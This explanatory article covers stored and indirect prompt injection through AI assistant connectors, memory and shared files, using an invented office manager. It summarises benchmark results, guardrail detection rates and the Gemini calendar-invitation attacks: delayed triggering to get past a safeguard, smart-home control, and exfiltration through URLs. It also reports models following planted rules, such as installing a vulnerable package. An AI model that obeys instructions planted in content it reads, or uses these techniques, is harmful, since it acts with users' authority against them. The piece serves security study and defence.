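# How connectors and shared tool state carry data between AI assistant sessions

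## Connectors, sessions and what survives a conversation

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude consists of a language model and an application around it. The model alone only produces text. To reach a mailbox or calendar, it needs a connector, an integration that lets the assistant read from or act in an outside service. OpenAI calls its connectors apps. Each connector gives the model tools, each of which performs one operation, such as searching mail or creating an event. According to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, Claude can send and forward email, accept or decline invitations, and share, move or trash files when Google's services are connected.

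A session is one bounded conversation or task run with an assistant. When it ends, the application discards the text that the model was working from, but outside services keep whatever the assistant did there. If the assistant books a meeting on Monday, a session that starts on Thursday can read the calendar entry. One session can therefore affect another through what it leaves in these services. Other people can also affect a session, because many of them can write to the same services.

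Consider Ruth, the invented office manager of a small building firm. Ruth has connected an assistant to her mail, her calendar, a folder of working notes and the spreadsheet that holds the firm's payroll. PromptArmor's *The Risks of Connectors in Your AI Applications*, a guide from a company that sells AI security monitoring, recommends checking every connector for private data, for text that outsiders can write, and for actions with lasting effects. For Ruth the check comes out roughly like this:

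| Store | Private content | Who else can write there | What the assistant can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | Contracts, staff correspondence | Anyone who has the address | Search, draft, send, forward |
| Calendar | Attendees, agendas, locations | Anyone who sends an invitation | Create, change and cancel events |
| Notes folder | Plans, meeting notes | Colleagues and outside partners with access to a file | Read, create and edit files |
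| Payroll file | Names, salaries, bank details | The firm's accountant | Read and edit |

No stranger can write to the payroll file. But the assistant that opens it is the same one that opens the mail.

### Connecting an account

Before the assistant can read anything in Ruth's accounts, she has to give it access, usually through OAuth, a standard that lets a person give one application limited access to an account at another company without sharing the password. Ruth clicks a button to connect and signs in to Google, which shows her the permissions, called scopes, that the assistant's provider has requested. xAI, for instance, always requests the scope for reading a Google calendar, and adds the one for changing events when its writing tools are on. Once Ruth approves, Google issues a credential, usually called a token, which the provider saves and uses for later requests. The connector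 can then reach whatever the signed-in account can see, according to one of Anthropic's setup guides. Ruth does this once per service, and her consent isn't tied to a particular question. A session next month that drafts a letter will use the same grant as today's session about meetings.

Many connectors send requests and replies in a common format, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *Architecture* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), part of the MCP specification, defines three roles: host, client and server. The host is the application in which the conversation runs. It creates a client for each connection, and each client communicates with exactly one server, the program that offers the tools and deals with the service behind them. By design, the full conversation stays with the host, and each server receives only the information it needs and cannot access other servers. However, the host combines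 the results from all the servers into one text for the model, so the model can receive an email and the payroll figures together even though Ruth's mail server cannot read the payroll file.

The protocol is very widely used. The Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement of July 2026 reports close to half a billion downloads a month for its main developer kits. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers published in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share of tools that take actions rather than only read data.

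### One question, from words to answer

Suppose Ruth opens a new chat and types "What is on my calendar today?"

The host first assembles the text the model will read. This text contains the provider's standing instructions, Ruth's question, perhaps some remembered facts about her, and a description of each available tool. In the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification, each description includes the tool's name, a readable explanation of what it does, and the parameters it expects.

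The model first outputs a structured request, which Ruth may never see. The request names a tool that lists calendar events and fills in the parameters with today's date. The model chose this tool based on the text it was given, without a programmer's rule linking Ruth's sentence to it. The Model Context Protocol documentation describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model selects and invokes them.

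For some operations, the host pauses at this point to ask the user for approval. By default, Claude asks before it sends, replies to or forwards an email. In Auto mode, it can take such actions without asking unless an automated check flags them as risky, and Anthropic warns that the check can miss some risky actions.

The client passes the request to the calendar server. The server queries Google with the saved credential, Google checks that the credential covers this calendar, and the events come back as text. In an example from the Model Context Protocol documentation, a request for the weather in New York returns a few words giving 72°F and partly cloudy skies, with no record of who or what wrote them. The reply to Ruth's request lists a site visit at ten and a call with the accountant at two. Whoever sent the invitations wrote the titles, places and descriptions.

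The host then appends the reply to the working text and runs the model again. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes this as a loop in which the model reads its context, proposes an action, and receives the result in its context for the next step. Once the events are in its context, the model may write Ruth's answer, or it may first call another tool, for example to open a document that the two o'clock invitation mentions. Each tool's result helps determine which tool the model calls next and with what parameters, so the sequence of calls is not fixed in advance.

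### What the session leaves behind

Ruth reads the answer and closes the chat. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, give a compact notation for what happens now. At each step the system builds the model's context C as

C = A(I, H, p, q)

where I stands for the developer's instructions, H for the history of the current session, q for the current input, and A for the procedure that combines them. The remaining term, p, is whatever the system has fetched from persistent state, which they write as P. Persistent state is anything that outlives a session and that a later session can read. When the chat closes, H drops out of use. P stays, and the next session draws its own p from it.

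P contains everything that could reach a later session, and p is the part that does. An old email that no session ever opens is in P but not in p, so it has no effect on any session. Some persistent state loads by default at the start of a session, and some enters only when a search or tool call fetches it.

Even Ruth's harmless question adds to P. The assistant only read the calendar, so the calendar is unchanged, but the provider usually keeps a transcript of the chat, which can include the events. Anthropic, for example, keeps data from its Google connectors with the chat in which Claude retrieved it, and deletes the data when the user deletes the chat. The assistant may also have saved a memory, such as that Ruth speaks to the accountant every month. According to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can create new memories while it works with connected information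 if the user has Memory on, though some sources and some app calls block this. A connected app may also receive relevant parts of the conversation and existing memories, which its operator handles under its own privacy policy.

Each of these remainders has a separate control. Disconnecting an app from ChatGPT stops future access but does not remove existing chats, saved files or memories. In both ChatGPT and Claude, deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that came from it. An assistant may well still have calendar data after a user disconnects the calendar.

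A store is a place that holds persistent state. Stores differ in who runs them and how a later session accesses them. The most familiar kind is a connected service, such as Ruth's mailbox, calendar or files. These existed before the assistant did, and people write to them all day. The assistant also writes to them when it saves a draft or books a meeting, and a later session reads them through a tool call.

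Assistant memory is information about the user that the assistant itself stores and then loads or searches in later sessions. In ChatGPT it began in April 2024 as a list of notes, most of them saved at the user's request. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the version that the company began releasing in June 2026, in which a background process builds a picture of the user from many conversations. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists content from connected apps such as Gmail among the possible sources. Claude saves memories as separate topics during the chat. On paid plans it can also search past chats, which Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* treats as a separate feature from memory. This section groups the two together because both can carry information from one conversation into a later one.

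Tool storage is the data that the connector, or the system that runs it, keeps, such as a cache, a search index or a half-finished job. Users are least likely to know about this store. OpenAI, for example, lets the administrators of some workspaces index a company's Google Drive in advance, and that index can continue to serve other authorised members after one of them disconnects a personal account. The July 2026 version of MCP removed the protocol's own sessions and made every request self-contained, but this ended only connection-level storage. A server can still carry data from one call to the next by issuing a handle, an identifier that the model receives from one tool and passes back to another. The Model Context Protocol announcement recommends this method.

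### Information and instructions

A later session can receive either information or instructions from these stores. Suppose a session on Monday reads the payroll file and saves a summary in the notes folder. On Thursday, Ruth asks for a project update to send to a client, and the assistant searches the notes and includes a salary figure in the draft. The information reached the draft without any attack. Now suppose a document in the same folder contains a sentence, written by an outsider, that tells any assistant reading it to include salary figures in its replies. If the assistant complies, it is following an instruction that came from the folder.

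The wording of a stored text does not settle whether it acts as information or as an instruction. A note that the accountant has a new email address reads like a plain fact, but if it is false, the next payroll summary goes to the wrong person, even though the note contains no command. Xie and colleagues therefore list false facts and planted preferences among an attacker's aims, along with changes in how the assistant uses its tools.

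Security researchers call the hidden sentence in the shared document an indirect prompt injection, meaning instructions in content that the assistant reads and then follows as if the user had given them. The attacker only needs a way to put text where the assistant will look, whereas a direct injection requires typing into the assistant. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) describes the idea and demonstrates it on applications the researchers built and on real systems, including Microsoft's Bing Chat.

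The weakness comes from how language models work. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application. SQL injection is a similar, older attack in which a visitor types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Developers can prevent it with parameterised queries, which fix in advance which parts of a query are data. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, whether the recruiter or the candidate wrote it. Developers can make prompt injection harder by training models to give priority to the real instructions or by marking outside content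 as data, but David C doubts that such measures will ever stop it completely.

An assistant that follows the planted line does so with the user's permissions. This part of the problem is called the confused deputy, a name that long predates language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Users could give the compiler the name of a file for its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write to files in a system directory so that it could collect usage statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing records. One user gave the name of the billing file as the destination for debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it, and the company lost its billing information.

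Hardy points out that every line of the compiler that wrote the output was correct. The problem was that it had authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and no way to specify which to use. Checking file names did not help, because any check would miss some sensitive file or block some legitimate use. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The user would then give the compiler a capability for the debugging file instead of a file name, and could not give it one for the billing records without already having it.

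Ruth's assistant is in the same position as the compiler. It has her authority over mail, files and payroll, and it reads text from people who don't have that authority. *DelegateGuard* (2026) treats this as the classic confused deputy problem, except that the attacker now reaches the assistant through the material the user wanted it to read. Surapani and colleagues make the same point about the inbox, which the assistant needs permission to open and which is also a source of hostile instructions.

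Hardy's remedy only partly applies to assistants. In the compiler, one piece of code wrote the statistics and another wrote the debugging output, so a programmer could give each the right permission. In an assistant, one model produces every request from one body of text, and no line of code shows which sentence prompted a given request. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to limit what a deceived assistant can do. Surapani and colleagues look for a remedy outside the model, at the moment of the tool call, when ordinary software could check whose authority the call uses and where the content behind it came from, but they count enforcement at that moment among the main unsolved problems.

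The second of those checks needs provenance, a record of where content came from and who wrote it. Persistent state makes that record easy to lose. Suppose the assistant reads a stranger's email in March and copies a line of it into Ruth's notes. In a different session in May, the assistant opens the notes while it also has access to the payroll file, and the line now appears in a document that Ruth's own assistant wrote. If the line is an instruction and the assistant follows it, this is a stored prompt injection, one that is saved in one session and takes effect in a later one.

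## Four steps by which one session can affect a later one

The stranger's line in Ruth's notes could have an effect in May only after four steps, which Xie and colleagues call injection, persistence, incorporation and activation.

| Step | What has to happen | Ruth's case |
|---|---|---|
| Injection | An outsider's text enters a session's context | In March the assistant reads a stranger's email |
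| Persistence | The session saves the text, or a version of it, where a later session can read it | The assistant copies a line into the notes folder |
| Incorporation | A later session brings the saved text into its own context | In May the assistant opens the notes |
| Activation | The text changes what the assistant writes or does | The assistant follows the line while it has access to the payroll file |

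An attack can stop at any of the four steps. If the assistant reads the email and saves nothing, the attack ends in March. If it does save something, it may not keep the stranger's wording, so a search of the store for the original sentence may find nothing. *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) counts a planted rule as retained even when the assistant's memory holds only a paraphrase with the same meaning.

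### The model in symbols

The expression C = A(I, H, p, q) from the previous section describes the context of a single session. To follow an attack across sessions, one also needs to know how persistent state P comes about and how a session draws p from it. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Plant, Persist, Trigger*, write the growth of persistent state as an update. With P as the letter for the state, it reads

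Pₜ₊₁ = f(Pₜ, hₜ)

Pₜ is the state when the assistant starts on the user's t-th request. The record of that request, hₜ, contains the user's words, the assistant's tool calls and their results. The function f stands for whatever turns this record into saved state, such as a memory feature or a file write. Because hₜ contains tool results, f's input can include a stranger's email.

Xie and colleagues sort the contents of P into three channels: the agent's memory, its files, and the state that tools or connected applications keep. With M, F and T for these,

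P = M ∪ F ∪ T

where ∪ joins the sets together. The part that a session reads has two sources:

p = D ∪ R

D is the part of P the host loads by default, and R is the part the session retrieves by searching, opening a file or calling a tool. R depends on the user's question and on what the model decides to look up, while D is the same whatever Ruth asks. The procedure A then combines p with the other inputs into C. Unless A marks the stranger's line, nothing in C distinguishes it from the notes around it.

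Li and colleagues also state when such an attack succeeds:

U(hₜ) = 0 and U(hₜ₊ₖ) = 1

U is 1 if the attacker achieves the aim while the assistant handles a given request, and 0 otherwise; k is the number of requests from planting to effect. The condition U(hₜ) = 0 excludes attacks that work immediately. The delay also makes the harm hard to trace, because the March session ends without incident and the log of the May session contains no hostile email, only Ruth's own notes.

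### Stored cross-site scripting

Xie and colleagues took their idea from cross-site scripting, an older attack on websites. An attacker gets a site to include a script in one of its pages, and a visitor's browser runs the script with the visitor's access to the site. MITRE's *CWE-79*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, lists three types, two of which are useful for comparison with assistants. In reflected cross-site scripting, the server returns the script immediately in its reply to a request. In stored cross-site scripting, the server saves the script in a database or message forum and includes it in a page later, possibly long after the attacker has left.

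*Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) applies this division to assistants. An ordinary indirect prompt injection resembles the reflected form, because the hostile text takes effect during the task that fetched it. An instruction that gets into the assistant's saved files resembles the stored form, because it can take effect whenever a session loads those files. The forum's database corresponds to Ruth's notes, the web page to the context C, and the browser to the model. In both cases the hostile text comes from a place on the victim's side.

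The comparison is much less helpful for finding a remedy. MITRE rates output encoding, together with related ways of escaping and quoting text, as the most effective protection. Its example is a chat message with the heart "<3". The character "<" can open a command in a web page, so the server replaces it with a code that the browser displays as a plain "<". A script typed into the same box would also appear as harmless text. This works because the language of web pages reserves particular characters for commands. English has no such characters, and "Send the summary to the new address" is the same string whether Ruth or a stranger wrote it.

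Prompt injection is also less predictable than script injection. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) finds that the two share a root cause, a lack of separation between instructions and data, but differ in the kind of outcome they produce. An injected script does the same thing each time, given the same page and browser, whereas a language model may ignore a stored instruction one day and follow it another. One failed attack is therefore weak evidence of safety, and researchers report success rates over many attempts.

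Attacks on assistants seem more likely to succeed when the planted instruction is stored, whereas MITRE says that cross-site scripting has the same consequences whether the script is stored or reflected. Li and colleagues tested 162 cases with planted instructions on seven models, both within a single request and across two. Within a single request, the attack succeeded in 8.8% of runs on average. The rate was 32.4% when the instruction came back through the agent's memory and 39.2% when it came back through skills, which are saved guides that the agent reuses for similar tasks. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the rate rose from 3.7% within a single request to 35.2% through memory. Each route used its own template for the hostile text, so differences in wording may explain some of the gap. Even so, how well a model resists an instruction in a new email is a poor guide to how well it will resist one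 in its own memory.

### Default loading and retrieval

The store largely determines how likely a saved text is to reach a later session. Brodt and colleagues distinguish "retrieval-dependent" from "retrieval-independent" persistence. Emails, calendar invitations and documents are retrieval-dependent, so hostile text in them has no effect until a search or tool call retrieves it. Their examples of retrieval-independent persistence are ChatGPT's memories and Gemini's saved information, which the application adds to every conversation. For Ruth, a planted line in an old email matters only if a question leads the assistant to that email, while the same line in a memory that loads by default is present even when she asks about the weather.

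Brodt and colleagues describe reactivation as probabilistic for stores that depend on retrieval and guaranteed for the others. The guarantee is only that the content enters the model's context, and the model can still disregard it. Not everything that products call memory loads by default. Some assistants search their records of earlier chats, so a line planted there, like one planted in the mailbox, has to be retrieved by a search before it can affect the session.

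A single folder can contain both files that load automatically and files that the agent has to open. Gadgil and colleagues tested Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, in the invented workspace of a software engineer. At the start of a session, Claude Code automatically loads CLAUDE.md, and Codex loads AGENTS.md. That file contains instructions to read other files, which hold the user's preferences and background knowledge, but their contents enter the session only if the agent opens them.

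In one test, the researchers planted a requirement in a preferences file to install an outdated software package with known vulnerabilities. Codex, running GPT-5.2, never installed the package, but it moved the requirement into AGENTS.md and advised the user to install the package. The test counts as a failed attack, even though every later session loads AGENTS.md.

### How XSPI-Bench measures the steps

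Xie and colleagues built a benchmark, XSPI-Bench, to measure the steps separately. It contains 486 cases from online shopping, travel and finance, and describes each attack by four properties:

X = (IS, PC, IM, AO)

IS stands for the injection source, PC for the persistence channel, IM for the incorporation mechanism and AO for the attacker's objective. For Ruth, the source would be an email, the channel a file, the mechanism opening that file, and the objective an action with payroll data. The cases cover all three channels and three kinds of objective: false facts, altered preferences and altered actions.

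The test agent resembles OpenClaw, an agent system that loads saved instruction files at the start of each session. It has a memory, a workspace of files and 14 tools. Eleven of the tools are general, including tools for email, files and memory, and three are specific to the domain. The researchers ran the agent with five models: GLM-5.1, GPT-5 mini, MiniMax-M2.7, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

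Every run starts in a new sandbox, an isolated test environment with fixed data. The agent receives the hostile request and may write something to the chosen channel. The researchers then end the session, discard its conversation history and start another session that keeps only the sandbox's state. The new session receives an ordinary request from the victim. Since H is empty at that point, any effect of the attack must have come through P.

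The researchers detect a write by comparing the sandbox before and after the session and checking the log of write operations. They detect incorporation by tracing which stored items entered the new context. They detect activation by examining the agent's output and tool calls, using fixed rules where possible and a language model as judge otherwise. Human checkers agreed with the judge in more than 98% of a random sample. The researchers ran each case three times.

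The overall success rate is then a product:

activated / attempts = (saved / attempts) × (incorporated / saved) × (activated / incorporated)

The three factors are the write rate, the incorporation rate and the activation rate. Each is calculated only over the cases that passed the previous step, so an activation rate of 100% can describe a small number of cases. Injection has no rate of its own because every run begins with the hostile text already in front of the agent. The write rate measures the persistence step.

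On average, 41.9% of attempts succeeded from start to finish. The averages for the three domains were between 40.0% and 45.0%, so the kind of business made little difference.

### Similar totals with different causes

The models differ greatly in where attacks fail. One contrast is between GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024. The GLM-5.1 figures are for online shopping.

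| Model | Write rate | Incorporation rate | Activation rate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 37.0% | 93.3% | 100% | 34.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.3% | 74.4% | 39.6% | 28.4% |

Attacks on GLM-5.1 and Llama-3.1-8B succeed at similar rates but mostly fail at different steps. Out of every 100 attempts on GLM-5.1, the agent saves the hostile text in 37, and about 35 of those succeed. Llama-3.1-8B saves the text in 96 attempts, brings it into the later session in about 72, and acts on it in 28.

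GLM-5.1 and Llama-3.1-8B would respond quite differently to a change in the system around them. Suppose a developer makes every store load by default, which raises incorporation to 100%, and the other rates stay the same. The total for GLM-5.1 rises from 34.5% to 37.0%, while the total for Llama-3.1-8B rises from 28.4% to 38.1% and becomes the higher of the two. GLM-5.1's total depends almost entirely on the write step, because hardly any planted text fails after that.

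XSPI-Bench also shows why attempts fail. Explicit refusals accounted for 71.3% of failed writes. In 79.4% of failures at incorporation, the later session never searched the store. In 52.7% of failures at activation, the agent kept to its existing criteria for a decision.

Only some of these failures reflect security. An agent that refuses to save a suspicious rule has resisted the attack, but one that never looks in its files has only missed the planted text, and would have missed a useful note too. The incorporation rate was always 100% for stores that load by default and averaged about 50% for stores that depend on retrieval. Most of that gap comes from agents not searching, so it may well shrink as developers make assistants check stored material more often.

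A low activation rate can also be accidental. When GPT-5.2 failed to install the outdated package in tests by Gadgil and colleagues, it had treated the requirement as legitimate but hadn't run the command. The researchers attribute the result to limited execution ability and warn against reading it as stronger security.

### Facts, actions and preferences

The attacker's objective made a larger difference than the domain. In XSPI-Bench, attacks that planted a false fact succeeded in 73.6% of attempts on average, attacks on the agent's actions in 35.5%, and attacks on its preferences in 6.8%. (The simple average of these is 38.6%, a little under the overall 41.9%, so the averages evidently do not weight the cases in the same way.)

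In Ruth's office, a false fact might be a new email address for the accountant. An altered action might be an extra recipient on every report, and an altered preference might be a rule to favour one supplier over cheaper ones. Xie and colleagues explain the ranking by how much the stored text has to override what the assistant already has. The assistant needs an address for the accountant and has no reason to doubt the one in the notes. A rule about suppliers has to override existing criteria, such as Ruth's wish to keep costs down.

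An earlier version of their paper tested three of the five models. Once a false fact was in the context of the later session, all three acted on it every time. Preferences failed at the later steps. GPT-5 mini saved the planted preference in 63.0% of attempts and incorporated 47.1% of the saved ones, but acted on none. Compared with plain wording, disguised wording raised GLM-5.1's write rate for preferences from 18.5% to 81.5% and its overall success rate from 3.7% to 18.5%. GPT-5 mini's write rate rose from 48.1% to 77.8%, but its success rate stayed at zero. Disguise evidently helps to get a preference into the store but helps much less with the steps after that.

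Li and colleagues found the same order with other models and another test environment. Across 150 cases with corrupted information, attacks succeeded in an average of 45.6% of runs, compared with 26.8% for planted instructions. In one simulated case, the user asks the agent to remove a discontinued product from an online shop, and the agent deletes a different one because the product number in its records came from the attacker. Asking the user to confirm would offer little protection here, because the user did ask for a deletion and would have to notice that the number was wrong.

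We can also check the multiplication against their figures. With memory and skills as the stores, the agents saved the corrupted information in 68.0% of runs, and the attack succeeded in 73.2% of those runs. The product, 49.8%, matches the average of their reported success rates for the two stores, 40.7% for memory and 58.8% for skills.

The low rate for preferences may not hold elsewhere. Gadgil and colleagues planted a rule in a behaviour file telling the assistant to recommend a particular credit card whenever the user asked about money, although another file in the workspace required neutrality between brands. GPT-5.5 recommended the card in all ten trials, while Claude Opus 4.7 did so in none of its ten.

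### Guardrails that examine one session at a time

Many developers add a guardrail, a separate model that screens text for attacks. Xie and colleagues tested four freely available guardrails, both in the session where the hostile text first arrives and in the later session where it reappears from the store. For the later session, they used only the cases that had completed the write and incorporation steps, so the two columns have different denominators.

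| Guardrail | Detected in the first session | Detected in the later session |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 14.8% | 36.2% |
| Prompt-Guard-86M | 3.7% | 15.3% |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 3.7% | 0.4% |
| Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M | 0.0% | 0.4% |

Even PIGuard, the best of them, missed almost two thirds of the planted texts in the later session. Llama Guard's poor result is the least surprising, because its makers trained it to recognise unsafe content in conversations, and a changed delivery date is not unsafe in that sense. Xie and colleagues attribute the results to a mismatch between guardrails that check each interaction in isolation and an attack that spans two.

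The content of the attacks probably matters as well. False facts were the most successful kind, and they contain no command for a classifier to detect. A guardrail could identify the accountant's new address as wrong only if it had the right one, or at least a record of who supplied the new one. A more sensitive classifier could detect more attacks, but its detection rate would be hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, since a guardrail that flagged every saved note would detect 100% of attacks. Li and colleagues had better results with a monitor that also checks proposed writes before they reach the store, which cut the average attack success rate on four models from 31.8% to 16.4%.

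### How far the figures apply to real assistants

XSPI-Bench's average of 41.9% is not an estimate of Ruth's risk with a commercial assistant, because the benchmark uses a simulated agent and mostly mid-range models. None of the five was the leading model of Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, and Llama-3.1-8B was already old at the time of the tests. The freshly prepared sandbox also holds far less than a mailbox with years of correspondence, where a planted message competes with more material for the assistant's attention.

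XSPI-Bench is most likely to overstate the danger at the write step, because it presents the hostile text to the agent as a request, which has a better chance of working than a sentence in the middle of a web page. During early exploration, Gadgil and colleagues tried to use untrusted outside content to make Claude Code and Codex overwrite their own memory files, and found that such attempts do not easily succeed. They then put the hostile text directly into the files and measured only what happened afterwards.

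Afterwards, Claude Opus 4.7 installed the vulnerable package in nine of ten trials and GPT-5.5 in eight. Both refused in all ten trials to follow a planted rule that would have exposed the user's private login key, but the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 followed it in eight of ten. The two stronger models resisted the plainly malicious request but usually followed the one that looked like routine maintenance. With ten trials per combination, small differences between models mean little, but the difference between zero and nine is hard to attribute to chance.

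Opus 4.7 also left hostile text in the file. In all ten sequences of three sessions, the rule about the login key was still there at the end, although Opus had never followed it. With the credit-card rule, Opus typically warned the user, ignored the rule in its answer and asked whether to delete it. Asking first is considerate, but a later session may run on another model. Gadgil and colleagues mention users who switch to a cheaper model as they approach their usage limit. If they switched to Haiku 4.5, it would open the file with the hostile text still in it.

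MemHarmBench gives another estimate for the later steps. Wang and colleagues constructed 288 cases, 192 of which hide the hostile rule in outside content. In one example, an imported note names the wrong company as the recipient of future reimbursements, and the agent saves this as a standing rule. After someone removes the note, the agent still puts the wrong company in an otherwise correct expense summary in a new session.

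Across four combinations of agent and model, the later session adopted the attacker's choice in 59.38% to 76.39% of the cases in which the agent had retained a rule from outside content. Retention was easier than in ordinary use because the first task explicitly asks the agent to adopt a workflow convention. The 41.9% from XSPI-Bench is not comparable with these figures because it counts all attempts. The nearest equivalent in XSPI-Bench is incorporation multiplied by activation, which is 93.3% for GLM-5.1 and 29.5% for Llama-3.1-8B.

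In 55.71% of the eligible runs, averaged over the four combinations, the agent adopted the attacker's choice, completed the legitimate task and showed no anomaly. A user would have no particular reason to check the work from these runs.

Li and colleagues tested whether the high rates were due to the simulated environment by repeating the attack in OpenCode, a working agent framework, with real file, database and web operations in isolated workspaces. The attack succeeded in 40.0% of tasks with Qwen3.5-Plus and 39.3% with DeepSeek-V3.2, with 150 tasks per model. The effect therefore also occurs outside simulation, although these are again not the strongest models. The simulated version included stronger ones, and its overall rates were 19.5% for GPT-5.4 and 47.5% for Gemini-3.1-Pro.

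In another respect, XSPI-Bench probably understates the risk. It tests the planted text in only one later session, while a real store may serve hundreds. Li and colleagues took the cases where the agent had saved the hostile text but the attack had failed, and tried once more in a new session. For Qwen3.5-Plus with planted instructions in memory, the cumulative share of saved texts that succeeded rose from 41.0% to 85.6%. An independent second attempt with the same odds would have raised it to only about 65%. With skills as the store, the share rose only from 27.2% to 28.6%. Extrapolating from one session's activation rate to many sessions could therefore overstate or understate the risk.

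The write rate also has a narrower meaning for connected services than for memory. An attacker who uses an email to change the assistant's memory needs the assistant to save something, but one who only leaves text in Ruth's inbox does not, because the mail server stores the message on arrival. Refusals by the assistant, which accounted for most of the failed writes in XSPI-Bench, can't prevent this storage. The success of such an attack depends on the spam filter, on whether a later session opens the message, and on what the model then does with it.

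## Email, calendars and files as places where instructions wait

Text that an outsider puts in Ruth's inbox, calendar or shared folder stays there without any help from the assistant. Google Calendar can add an event as soon as the invitation arrives, and a partner with editing rights can type directly into a document. Until somebody deletes the text, the assistant will see it again in every later session where it reads that message, event or document, even if it ignored the text before.

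### Invitations that took control of Gemini

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) gives the most detailed demonstration, using Google's assistant, Gemini. The researchers attacked their own accounts through Gemini's web app, its mobile app and the Gemini-powered Google Assistant. They put instructions in calendar event titles and email subject lines, then asked Gemini everyday questions, such as what was on the calendar that week. They assumed an attacker who knows the victim's email address but has no inside access or machine learning expertise.

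Gemini divides its work between an orchestrator, the central model that talks to the user and plans the steps, and separate agents for services such as Calendar, Gmail and Google Home. Only the orchestrator can start an agent. Each agent keeps its working text private and returns only its output to the orchestrator. But the Calendar agent's output consists of event titles and other details written by whoever sent the invitation, so an attacker's title reaches the orchestrator, which can then start any other agent.

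Gemini also had a safeguard that kept an injected instruction from starting an unrelated agent immediately. The researchers got around it by delaying the action, a technique security researcher Johann Rehberger had published earlier. The event title contained an instruction to do nothing until the user's next ordinary remark. In one test, the user asked for the week's events. When the user then thanked Gemini for the answer, Google Home opened the apartment's windows. The delay works only within one conversation, but the event stays in the calendar, so a new conversation about the same week can start the sequence again.

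On Android phones, Gemini could open other applications too. The researchers used this to start a Zoom call that streamed the victim's video. They also sent the titles of six meetings to an outside server by making the phone's browser open a web address that contained the titles.

Nassi and colleagues rated 14 threats with a method that they adapted from a cybersecurity standard for cars:

| Risk | Threats |
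|---|---|
| Critical | Streaming the user's video, opening windows, copying out emails, a worm that spreads by email |
| Very high | Copying out meeting details, phishing |
| High | Abusive replies, turning on the boiler, switching lights, locating the user |
| Medium | Spam, deleting events, downloading a file to the phone |
| Low | False information through Gemini's saved memory |

Each rating combines impact with likelihood. Impact is the worst of four kinds of damage: financial, operational, safety and privacy. Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3. Most of the attacks score 3 for equipment (a laptop is enough), 2 for expertise, 3 for opportunity, 2 for knowledge of the target, 3 for preparation time and 2 for the user's part. These average 2.5, just above the 2.4 threshold for "very likely". Phishing scores 0 for the user's part because the victim also has to type in a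 password or card number, so it counts only as "likely".

The researchers rated 73% of the threats as high risk or above. Their own list has ten out of 14, or 71%; the higher figure fits 11 out of 15, with the Zoom attack counted once for the calendar and once for email. Both percentages describe expert ratings, and the study does not report how often the attacks worked over repeated attempts. The researchers did not newly demonstrate all 14 threats. They rely on Rehberger's earlier work for the attack on saved memory, and they present the worm as something an attacker could build from the email theft.

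### Would the user notice?

Ruth might not spot a strange title in her own calendar. Tom's Guide's *Google Calendar bug uses Gemini to take over smart home devices* explains that the list of events shows only five, with the rest behind a "Show more" button. An attacker who sends several invitations can push the hostile one out of sight, while Gemini still reads the whole list.

Some text characters do not appear on the screen but still reach the model. In October 2025, researchers showed that Gemini would act on them. According to the OECD's *Google Gemini AI Vulnerable to ASCII Smuggling Attacks, No Fix Planned* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, the effects could extend to email and calendar events, and Google declined to fix the problem at that time.

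A setting determines whether a stranger's invitation appears in a user's calendar. Google lets users add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after they respond by email. Nassi and colleagues suspect that most people keep the default. They note that another deterrent is Google's warning that the known-senders option may reveal to senders that they are not in the user's contacts. That option also doesn't protect against a colleague, a former friend or anyone else who has already corresponded with the victim.

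Criminals already use this route for ordinary phishing. Rapid7's *When Your Calendar Becomes the Compromise* (2025) describes how they place events in people's calendars without any action by the recipient, often past the filters that check email. Malwarebytes' *malicious google calendar invites could expose private data* (2026) recommends declining or ignoring invitations from unknown senders. Ignoring them is poor protection if the calendar has already added the event, because the assistant will read it whether or not Ruth has replied, so it is better to change the setting that adds events automatically.

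### Google's changes and a way around them

Nassi and colleagues reported their findings to Google in February 2025, about six months before the public demonstration. In that time, Google added more user confirmation requests for risky operations on Workspace data, actions that span applications, and device control. It also improved its filtering of suspicious links and added a classifier that looks for malicious instructions in content. Google then reran the original attacks, with many variations, and reported that its defences stopped them.

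The researchers estimated the effect of five protections, including stricter separation between agents and a comparison of what the assistant does with and without the outside content. An attacker would then need a cluster of graphics processors, detailed knowledge of the defences and several months of preparation. On these assumptions, the likelihood score falls to about 1.2, or "unlikely", and no threat remains above medium risk.

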